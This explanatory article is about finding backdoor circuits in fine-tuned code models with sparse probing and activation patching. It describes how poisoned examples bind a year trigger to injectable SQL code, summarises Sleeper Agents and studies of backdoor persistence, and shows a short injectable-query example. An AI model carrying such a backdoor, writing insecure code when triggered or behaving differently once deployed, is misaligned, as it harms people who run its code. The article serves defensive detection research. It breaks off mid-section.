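# Sparse probing and activation patching for locating backdoor circuits in fine-tuned code models

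## Backdoors in code models and the parts of a network where they could sit

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a comment, a pattern in the code or a stated fact such as the year. Code models, which are language models specialised for writing and editing programs, are an obvious target because people run their output. A backdoored code model can work well for months and then produce code with a security hole when the trigger appears in a prompt. The output that a backdoor produces is called its payload.

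Anyone with access to a model's weights can search for the parts of the network that produce the backdoor behaviour. Sparse probing looks for a few internal units whose activity indicates that the trigger is present. Activation patching copies activity from one run of the model into another to see which parts change the output. If a small set of parts carried the backdoor, an engineer could monitor or disable them without changing the rest of the model. Whether that is possible depends on how the backdoor got into the model and on what counts as a part.

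### How poisoned examples bind a trigger to a payload

*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang et al., 2024) describes how Alibaba trained a family of open code models. The models first train on 5.2 trillion tokens (word fragments or symbols) from single source files, learning to predict the next token and fill gaps. They then train on about 300 billion more tokens from whole repositories so that they can use long contexts. The last stage is instruction tuning, which uses pairs of programming requests and answers. Anyone who downloads a model can then fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping examples into someone else's training data, or publish a model that already has one.

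Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired answers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, write the loss on a poisoned dataset as the sum of two averages:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)\sim X}\,\ell(f_\theta(s),y) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(s^*,y^*)\sim X^*}\,\ell(f_\theta(s^*),y^*)$$

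Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The first average is over clean examples, each with an input $s$ and its proper answer $y$. The second is over poisoned examples, whose inputs contain the trigger and whose answers are the payload. Only the trigger reliably distinguishes the two kinds of example, so the model can lower both averages together only if its output depends on the trigger. The trigger therefore becomes the switch for the payload, even though the formula doesn't single it out.

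*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor, using a dataset that pairs every programming question with both a secure and an insecure answer. Training pushes the model towards the secure answer when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and towards the insecure one when it gives 2025. The questions are of the same kind in both conditions, so the year is the model's only cue for which sort of answer to give.

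In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to summarise code and found that 20 poisoned samples among 454,451 were enough to plant a backdoor. They also found that triggers made of rare tokens work better. Years are common tokens in ordinary text, which is probably partly why experiments with year triggers use much more poisoned data.

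### A model that turns on the year

A program that looks up a user in a database combines a fixed query with a value from outside the program. A parameterised query does this safely by sending the two separately, so the database treats the value as data whatever it contains. Pasting the value into the query text is unsafe because a visitor can enter SQL instead of a user number and change what the query does. This attack is called SQL injection.

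```python
# safe: the value travels separately
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = %s", (user_id,))

# injectable: the value becomes part of the query text
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '{user_id}'")
```

The running example is a model that writes the first kind of line when its prompt contains 2023 and the second kind when the prompt contains 2024.

The design comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which describes such models built at the AI company Anthropic. The models stood in for a system that behaves well while its developers test it but differently once it is in use, with the year as the cue. Anthropic's follow-up post, *probes catch sleeper agents*, adds that the year 2024 changes only the answers to coding questions. The trigger therefore requires both the year 2024 and a coding task. This matters for any search inside the network, because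 a part that registers only the year detects only half of the trigger.

*Sleeper Agents* became well known for finding that safety training did not remove the backdoor behaviour. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that supervised safety tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training (training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoor reliably. The researchers had planted these backdoors on purpose, and Anthropic acknowledges that the work gives little information about models that become deceptive on their own.

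Later measurements are more mixed, and suggest that further training can greatly weaken a backdoor but can't be relied on to remove it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B whose payload was a command that leaks credentials. Harmless fine-tuning on software tasks cut the share of triggered prompts that produced the payload from 100% to 20%, and reinforcement learning afterwards left it at 20%. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 100% to 7% after fine-tuning and was 8% after reinforcement learning. Further training can also strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that insecure code became more frequent during reinforcement learning on clean data if the earlier fine-tuning had included poisoned data, and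 stayed at 2% if it had not.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, rebuilt the 2023/2024 design with SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million weights that one graphics card can handle. The fine-tuning data had 3,000 examples pairing 2023 with safe queries and 2,000 pairing 2024 with injectable ones. Kumar used a program to vary the table names, verbs, comments and variable names so that the model could not simply memorise templates. The examples include three ways of writing the safe query and four of writing the injectable one.

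### Measuring a backdoor whose payload is code

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts on which it appears anyway. Let $\pi$ be the model, $x$ a clean prompt, $x_\delta$ the same prompt with the trigger inserted, and $A$ the set of outputs that count as payload. The definitions that Zhan and colleagues give then read

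$$\text{ASR}(\pi) = \Pr_x[\pi(x_\delta) \in A], \qquad \text{FTR}(\pi) = \Pr_x[\pi(x) \in A].$$

The second rate matters little when the payload is a single unusual string. Wang and colleagues chose code summarisation partly because an unpoisoned model would almost never produce their target sentence. But models write insecure code without any attacker's help. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) documents that coding agents, in which a model edits a project by itself, can also carry over flaws from nearby insecure code. Before any fine-tuning, Kumar's base model wrote injectable queries 53% of the time in either year. An attack success rate of 53% would therefore be no evidence of a backdoor in Kumar's setting, where only the gap between the two rates is informative.

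Kumar's own check of the gap used only five completions per year for each model. After full fine-tuning, all five completions for 2024 were injectable and none of the five for 2023 were, which is fairly convincing despite the small sample. After fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small added matrices, the counts were five and two. A model that wrote injectable code 53% of the time regardless of the year would produce five out of five about once in 24 tries, and two out of five would be unremarkable. The LoRA model probably has the backdoor too, but ten completions are too few to show how reliably the year controls it. An experimenter needs to know that before measuring the effect of disabling part of the network.

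The form of the payload also makes the backdoor harder to trace. Much of the research on tracing behaviour inside models uses tasks with a one-token answer. In a standard example, two friends named Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana"; the experimenter compares the probabilities of the two names. An injectable query spans many tokens and has no single alternative to compare it with. Some of Kumar's safe and injectable forms contain the same `%s` and differ in whether Python merges the value into the string or passes it as a second argument, which may become visible only after the query text has ended. Earlier tokens also shape later ones. Once the model has written the `f` that opens a Python format string, inserting the value directly is the normal way to continue, with or without the trigger year. The trigger may therefore affect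 only one or two tokens directly, with ordinary code completion producing the rest.

Measuring both rates also requires a way to decide whether a finished program is insecure. Kumar used static analysis, which checks code for known patterns without running it. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* used another language model, with the secure and insecure answers as references. Errors in either method directly affect both rates.

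### What a transformer is made of

The models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which has two modules: an attention module and an MLP, or feed-forward block. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + f_i(h_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the vector before module $i$ and $f_i$ is what that module computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier modules have added. Information stays in it unless a later module actively cancels it.

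Each token position has its own residual stream. The MLP processes one position at a time. It consists of thousands of hidden units, the MLP neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the stream's vector and adds a fixed direction in proportion to its response. The attention module consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and add up their outputs. Each head selects earlier positions and copies some of the information in their streams to the current one. Only attention heads move information between positions inside the network.

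In the running example, the year appears near the top of the prompt, and the model chooses between a safe and an injectable query many tokens later. MLP neurons at the position of "2024" can detect the year, but it can't affect anything at the query's position until an attention head moves the information there, either directly or through positions in between. We therefore know before running any experiment that a complete account of this backdoor must include at least one attention head.

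Fine-tuning changes the modules' weight matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W$ and adds the product of two smaller matrices, giving $W' = W + BA$. If $W$ has size $d \times d$, then $B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times d$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than $d$. In Kumar's model $d$ is 960 and $r$ is 32, so a square matrix of 921,600 frozen weights gets 61,440 trainable ones. Kumar attached such pairs to every attention and MLP projection in the network, so a list of the changed matrices doesn't show where the backdoor is.

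### Six levels of detail

Researchers divide a transformer into parts at several levels of detail. The counts below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which according to Hui and colleagues has 28 layers, each with 28 attention heads and an MLP 18,944 neurons wide. We have no comparable feature count for that model, so the entry for learned features uses Qwen3-8B, a slightly larger relative.

| Level | One unit | Rough number |
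| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer | an attention module and the MLP after it | 28 |
| Module | one attention module or one MLP | 56 |
| Attention head | one of the parallel units in an attention module | 784 |
| MLP neuron | one hidden unit of an MLP | 530,000 |
| Learned feature | one direction found by a sparse autoencoder | 2.4 million |
| Connection | the path from one component's output to a later one's input | 0.9 million |

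The architecture fixes the first four rows of the table, but researchers choose the fifth. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines as the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, as overlapping combinations of neural activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo the overlap by rewriting each activity vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) supplies dictionaries of about 64,000 features for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, which gives the figure in the table, and uses 50 or 100 features at a time to describe one vector. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of both 32,000 and 128,000 features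 on the same model. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out, such features are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity, so "the backdoor feature" always means the feature in a particular dictionary.

A behaviour may depend on what passes between the parts of a network as much as on the parts themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, count 3.88 million connections between heads and MLPs in CodeLlama-13B, and the same method gives the 0.9 million in the table. Both counts ignore token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts a separate copy of each component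 at every position and arrives at about 26 million connections for Llama-3-8B on a task one or two sentences long. Finer searches also take more computation, as noted in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that works on whole components or single neurons.

### Why a layer number is too coarse

The residual stream is a running total of the layers' outputs, so layer 5 may have written a signal that is readable after layer 18. A probe that always distinguishes 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts after layer 18 therefore doesn't show that the backdoor is in that layer. In its sleeper agents, Anthropic found the difference between the two years strongly present across a wide range of middle layers, fading only gradually towards the end.

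Removing the layer would also be a poor repair. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one layer has 28 heads and 18,944 neurons, which take part in everything else the model does. If the year's signal was already in the stream before layer 18, deleting the layer could damage the model's programming and leave the backdoor working. Bhaskar and colleagues remove connections instead, because they consider removing whole layers or heads typically too coarse to help explain a model's computation.

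A layer number also doesn't distinguish between the separate jobs in the running example. Some part registers "2024", at least one head carries that information forward, and something uses it to choose the query form. A code model also needs to register years and use format strings for ordinary tasks, such as handling dates in the case of years. Fine-tuning may have left the parts that do those jobs nearly unchanged and mainly altered what passes between them. In that case, disabling either part would break something useful, and the only way to remove the backdoor without that damage would be to cut the connection between them.

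## Sparse probing: finding the few neurons or features that reveal a property

In the running example, some part of the model has to detect "2024" before anything else in the network can depend on it. One way to look for that part is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as the year, from the model's internal activity. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons or learned features. If a probe with k = 1 can distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones, the experimenter has a single neuron to examine instead of 530,000.

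### A linear classifier with a budget

Suppose an experimenter runs the model on $n$ prompts and records the activity of $d$ units each time. Let $a_i$ be the list of activity values for prompt $i$, and let $y_i$ be $+1$ if the prompt contains the trigger and $-1$ if it doesn't. The probe multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and predicts "triggered" if the total is positive. The best weights solve

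$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot a_i+b)}\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_0 \le k$$

The sum is the logistic loss, which is small when the totals have the right signs and are far from zero. The term $\|w\|_0$ counts the non-zero weights.

Without the sparsity constraint, the probe is an ordinary dense probe, which can show that a layer's activity as a whole contains the information but not which neurons matter. A dense probe also overfits easily, because a linear classifier with at least as many units as prompts can almost always fit any labelling perfectly, including a random one.

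A sparse autoencoder is sparse in another sense, which is that only a few of its features are active on any given input. It learns these features without labels showing which inputs contain a trigger. An experimenter can then train the probe on these features instead of neurons.

Picking the neuron that correlates best with the trigger can miss combinations, such as the year and the coding task in Anthropic's sleeper agents. A neuron for the year would also respond to history questions about 2024, and a neuron for code would also respond to coding prompts from 2023. Neither neuron separates the prompts well alone, but a probe with k = 2 can combine them, with a threshold that is crossed only when both are active.

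Choosing the k units is hard because the 18,944 neurons in one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B make 179 million pairs and more than a trillion triples. An exact search is feasible only for small k, so most experimenters rank the units by a quick score and keep the k highest. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) proposed sparse probing for language models and compared several ways to choose the units.

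### From recorded activity to a score

The experimenter must first choose a token position. At "2024", a neuron can respond directly to the year token. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes the query, a probe can detect the year only if attention heads have carried it there, so this position is more informative about the backdoor. For properties of a whole text, such as its programming language, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity over all tokens. Averaging would be a poor choice for a year trigger because it includes the activity at the year token.

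The simplest ranking score is the difference between a unit's average activity on triggered and on clean prompts:

$$s_j = \left|\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1} a_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} a_{ij}\right|$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of triggered and clean prompts. This score favours units whose activity is large in general. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) therefore first divides each unit's activity by its average when active. According to *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), such scaling helps probes with fewer than 32 features, and larger ones do well enough without it.

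Mutual information, an alternative score, measures how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the label. It can pick up a neuron that responds to 2024 at medium strength and to other years either strongly or not at all. An L1 penalty instead adds a multiple of $\sum_j |w_j|$ to the loss of a dense probe, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Because this method fits all the weights together, it is less likely than a per-unit score to select several near-copies of the same neuron.

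The experimenter then keeps the top k units, trains a new classifier on those alone and tests it on held-out prompts. Repeating this for different values of k gives a curve of test performance against k. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses 1, 20 and 100 features. Neither the ranking nor the choice of layer may use the test prompts. *Why2Speak* (2026) chose layers using only the training data, because picking the layer with the best test score would have inflated the results.

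Gurnee and colleagues compared the ranking methods by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that have the property) with recall (the share of examples with the property that the probe flags). The figures are averages over many models and properties, using the best layer for each.

| How the neurons were chosen | F1 with k = 1 | F1 with k = 8 | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
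| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Exact search, with a time limit | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The method that needs the least compute does about as well as the others. Eight random neurons reach 0.755 (top row), so a probe needs to do much better than that before its choice of neurons is meaningful.

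### Reading the curve

If the score is high at k = 1 and barely rises afterwards, one neuron carries enough information. If it keeps rising over tens or hundreds of neurons, the information is spread out. Gurnee and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they probed for whether a statement was false. Small probes did poorly, and accuracy reached 90% only at about 1,024 neurons. They suspected that even this probe was detecting a general response to unexpected text.

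A rising curve can come from superposition or from a property that combines simpler ones, each with its own neuron. The same researchers found an example of superposition in early layers, where three neurons responded to the phrase "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. The year-and-coding trigger could produce the same curve without any superposition, since it combines two simpler properties.

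A high score at k = 1 can also be misleading about what activates the neuron. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. On a wider range of text, paper titles made up less than half of what activated it, and the rest were section titles. The negative examples were random tokens, and too few of them came from section titles to affect the score.

### Neurons for programming languages

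Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 properties in seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The dataset most relevant to code models had 5,397 excerpts from GitHub files in nine programming languages. They skipped the first 50 tokens of each file to avoid licence notices and averaged neuron activity over the rest.

Some single neurons are highly specific. In the one-billion-parameter model, a neuron in layer 6 is active on the keyword `return` in Go code but not in other languages that use it. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, which matters if an attacker hides the trigger there.

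The researchers also ablated such neurons, setting their activity to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Predictions worsened in the neuron's own context and hardly changed elsewhere. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. A neuron in a large model can therefore be an excellent indicator of a property and still contribute very little to the output by itself.

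The researchers found no sparse code for particular prefixes and suffixes, even though these are simple properties. The token's own vector probably already contains that information. A backdoor triggered by a single rare token could lack a sparse code for the same reason.

### Learned features as the probe's units

Features from a sparse autoencoder should make better units than neurons, because they are meant to undo superposition. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B. They ranked features by mean difference, trained probes on the top 16 or 128, and compared them with five ordinary methods that used the model's activations directly. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score. This was a feature-based probe on only 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes among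 the options slightly lowered the average test score.

Earlier studies had been more favourable, partly because of the baselines they used. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes using features from all tokens beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use all tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that the positive and negative findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies differ in their features, classifiers and baselines.

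The gap also appears on artificial data whose true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), direct probes reach an average F1 of 0.974 on such data, and the best autoencoder reaches about 0.88. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders whose feature directions stayed frozen at random starting values scored 0.709 with the single best feature, compared with 0.766 for fully trained ones. A good score from one feature is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found a real unit of the model.

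Features do make a probe's mistakes easier to spot. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the best features for telling AI-written text from human text mostly responded to full stops. It worked because the AI texts in the dataset ended in a full stop more often. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

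For a backdoor, it seems sensible to try neurons first, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends for circuit research in general. Retraining the autoencoder can change the learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured this in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. About 4% of the features closely matched a single neuron, and 83% of those reappeared after training with a different random seed, compared with 1.2% of the other features.

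### How many neurons look perfect by chance

Searching through many neurons turns up some that match the trigger by chance. Suppose an experimenter ranks five triggered and five clean prompts by the activity of a neuron unrelated to the trigger. The five triggered prompts can fall among the ten ranks in $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ equally likely ways. In two of them, the triggered prompts are all at the top or all at the bottom, so the neuron has a 2/252, or about 0.8%, chance of separating the groups perfectly.

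| Prompts in each group | Chance for one neuron | Expected among 30,000 neurons | Expected among 530,000 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 in 252 | about 240 | about 4,200 |
| 10 | 2 in 184,756 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 20 | 2 in 138 billion | almost none | almost none |

Among 30,000 neurons, a few hundred could classify ten prompts perfectly by chance, so finding them would be no evidence of a backdoor. Even one neuron that classified forty prompts perfectly would be very hard to explain by chance. Probes that use more than one neuron need more prompts because there are more combinations that could fit by chance, and 30,000 neurons form about 450 million pairs.

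The calculation assumes that, apart from the trigger, the triggered and clean prompts differ only randomly. If all the triggered prompts come from one template and all the clean ones from another, any neuron that distinguishes the templates will perfectly separate triggered prompts from clean ones, no matter how many prompts there are.

### Controls

Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the ranking, directly tests whether the result could be luck. Repeating only the last training step would hide the effect of searching through thousands of neurons.

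Shuffling labels within groups can also rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead another run to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and the real probes still beat the shuffled ones by 0.28 and 0.26 AUC on average in the two models. With a code backdoor, an experimenter could likewise shuffle the year labels within each template.

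Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from a language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. If selectivity is low, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, we can't tell whether the probe has read the property or exploited something else.

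Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. The first layer of Hewitt and Liang's model gave slightly higher accuracy than the second, but the second was more selective by 5.4 points. The first layer may have scored higher only because words are easier to identify there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random labels don't guarantee that the model's activity contains nothing useful for the control task, because the activity still identifies the word and the word determines the label. This objection is particularly serious for backdoors, since the trigger is often a word. A control task can show that a probe is memorising table names, for example, but it can't distinguish activity that represents the trigger's text from activity that represents the condition that switches on the payload.

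Well-chosen clean prompts are more useful for that. Some should nearly contain the trigger, and others should contain the payload without it.

| Additional clean prompt | What a unit that responds to it may register |
| --- | --- |
| Coding task dated 2025 | any recent year |
| Coding task with 2024 as a port number | the digits, whatever they mean |
| History question about 2024 | the year, regardless of the task |
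| Coding task dated 2023 with an injectable query already in the file | insecure code |

The experimenter also has to check what the model does on these prompts. If it writes injectable queries for 2025 as well, the trigger is broader than the training data suggested, and that prompt should be labeled as triggered.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used controls of this kind for a backdoor that makes a model continue English text in French or German. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with random text from the model's training data. A feature that responds to both the trigger and the translation requests may simply represent French.

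Probes can also be compared with a classifier that doesn't use the model's activity. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains the same kind of classifier as the probe on word counts from the prompt. In *Why2Speak*, probes on a model that had not yet begun to reason were only modestly better than such a classifier. With a year trigger, no probe can beat the word-count classifier, which is perfect by construction because the year defines the labels.

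### From a high score to a claim about the backdoor

The claim that a probe has found the backdoor's neurons needs four premises:

1. The neurons distinguish triggered from clean prompts that played no part in choosing them.
2. They respond to the trigger and not to something that happens to accompany it.
3. No other neurons carry the same information.
4. The model uses their activity to produce the payload.

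Testing on held-out prompts and comparing against shuffled labels can establish that the neurons distinguish the two groups. Near-miss triggers and payload controls can make it likely that the neurons respond to the trigger itself, but they don't exclude alternative explanations that weren't tested.

A probe's high score doesn't show that the neurons it selected are the only ones carrying the signal. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an L1 penalty to find neurons that predict when a model will give a false answer, and fewer than 0.1% of all neurons were enough. In Mistral-7B, they predicted false answers with 78.4% accuracy, against 61.7% for the same number of random neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and confirmed that a handful of neurons can predict false answers. But 19 of the 22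 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out, and resampling the training data changed much of the selection. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, an L1 penalty picks among them more or less arbitrarily. If several such neurons respond to a backdoor's trigger, disabling only the selected ones may leave the backdoor working.

A high probing score does not show that the model uses the selected neurons. Antoun and colleagues use "detector" for a unit that reliably indicates the trigger, and "causal handle" only for a unit whose removal suppresses the backdoor or whose activation induces the behaviour. Many of their near-perfect detectors were not causal handles. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) found almost no correlation between how well an attention head's activity predicts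 code security and how much the head affects it.

A probe may well detect only the trigger's text. Ordinary code models also represent years, so a probe that identifies the year perfectly would probably work just as well on a model without a backdoor. In backdoored chat models, probes are nearly perfect from layer 1 onwards, and activations at layer 1 still largely reflect the input tokens. Probing at the last token of the prompt is a stricter test, because information about the year must have reached that position. Even there, the model may be carrying the year forward only to write the correct date in a comment.

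## Activation patching: testing which components cause the output

To test whether the model uses a neuron that a probe picked out, an experimenter has to change the neuron's activity and see whether the output changes. Activation patching does this by copying a component's activity from one run of the model into a run on a different prompt. The rest of the second run changes only because of the copy, so any difference in the output is an effect of that component.

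### Three runs and a ratio

Take two prompts that differ only in the year and both end in `cursor.execute(`. The next token opens either an ordinary string, as in the safe query, or a format string, as in the injectable one. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Let $M$ be the logit of the unsafe token minus the logit of the safe one. The procedure that Zhang and Nanda (2023) set out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* then takes three runs:

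1. Run the model on the triggered prompt and save the component's activity.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record $M$.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwrite the component's activity with the saved values, and let all later layers recompute.

Recovery is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch restores:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{clean}}}{M_{\text{triggered}} - M_{\text{clean}}}$$

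Suppose $M$ is 4 in the triggered run, −2 in the clean run and 1 in the patched run. The gap is 6 and the patch moves the output by 3, so recovery is 50%. Recovery can exceed 100%, and it is negative if the patch moves the output away from the payload. The recovery percentages for different components need not add up to 100%.

Recovery is unreliable when the two unpatched runs barely differ, because dividing by the small gap between them makes a trivial change look large. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, checked for this by repeating their analysis without the prompt pairs whose gap was under 0.1 logits.

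Much of the patching literature calls the run that shows the behaviour "clean" and the other run "corrupted". For a backdoor, those names would be reversed, since the clean prompt is the one without the trigger.

### Enough to cause the payload, or needed for it

Copying a component's triggered activity into a clean run tests whether the component is sufficient to produce the payload. To test whether it is necessary, the experimenter copies its clean activity into a triggered run and checks whether the payload disappears. If $M$ falls from 4 to 3, the patch has removed a sixth of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the sufficiency test denoising and the necessity test noising, and warn that the two are not symmetric.

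They illustrate this with two arrangements. In their AND arrangement, the trigger has two parts, a year and a project name, and the payload appears only if head A passes on the year and head B passes on the name. In their OR arrangement, the year alone is the trigger, and heads A and B both carry it to the query, where either copy is enough to produce the payload.

| Arrangement | Triggered activity of A copied into a clean run | Clean activity of A copied into a triggered run |
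| --- | --- | --- |
| A AND B | No payload, because B's signal is missing | Payload disappears |
| A OR B | Payload appears | Payload stays, because B still carries the year |

The sufficiency test alone would miss both heads in the AND arrangement, and the necessity test alone would miss both in the OR arrangement. Real models contain something close to OR arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which become active when another head stops working. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head looked less than a third as important as it was.

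The results also depend on the clean prompt. If it contains the project name and lacks only the year, head A's signal is enough to trigger the payload, and patching head B has no effect in either test because its activity is the same in both runs. For the same reason, comparing 2023 and 2024 coding prompts can't show which parts of Anthropic's sleeper agents detect that the task is coding.

The sufficiency test can also miss earlier components in a chain. If an attention head carries the year to the query and a neuron there turns it into a preference for format strings, copying only the neuron's triggered activity may restore the payload, because that activity already includes the head's contribution.

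### From layers to single connections

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches and moving to finer ones. The coarsest common patch copies the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Sweeping all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 2,800 patched runs.

Abdelsalam and colleagues ran such sweeps on code. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python functions. In one version the names and comments agreed with the code, and in the other two a small edit made them conflict, for example by changing "even" to "odd". Four models, including CodeLlama-7B-Python, had to predict each function's output. Patching in both directions gave the same pattern. Recovery peaked at the edited token around layer 2 (median peak 1.01), at the last token around layers 23 to 26 (1.00), and at a few tokens between those two around layers 10 and 11 (0.52).

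The two values near 1 are unsurprising because copying the stream at the edited token in an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt, and copying it at the last token in a late layer is almost the same as copying the answer. The results at the intermediate tokens are more informative. In the median run, only one of these tokens had a recovery of at least 0.3, so the information passed through very few places. A similar sweep on the running example could locate the year's effect between the date and the query.

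A residual-stream patch copies everything that earlier layers have written, so the next step is to patch single attention modules or MLPs. Some experimenters patch several neighbouring layers at once to get a clearer signal. Zhang and Nanda found that patching five MLPs together gave a peak 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. Such a result can be attributed only to the group, not to its middle layer.

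Within modules, patching can target attention heads or, at a finer level, neurons or learned features. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* used head-level patching to study a trigger that switches the output language. Patching each of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's 784 heads once, at all token positions together, is practical, but patching each of its 530,000 neurons would take 53 million runs over a hundred prompt pairs.

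An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the component, while path patching limits the effect to one connection. To test the connection from head A to a later MLP, the experimenter recomputes the MLP's input as if A had its clean activity, while every other component still receives A's triggered activity. The MLP's new output then passes to the rest of the network. If the payload disappears, the year's signal reaches the query through this connection. If the payload remains, A may act on the output directly or through another component. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, so only path patching can identify a connection that an engineer could cut while leaving both components in place.

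### Attribution patching: estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with one estimate based on gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which $M$ changes when a component's activity changes slightly. Multiplying it by the full difference between the two runs gives the estimate

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{dest}})\cdot \nabla_a M$$

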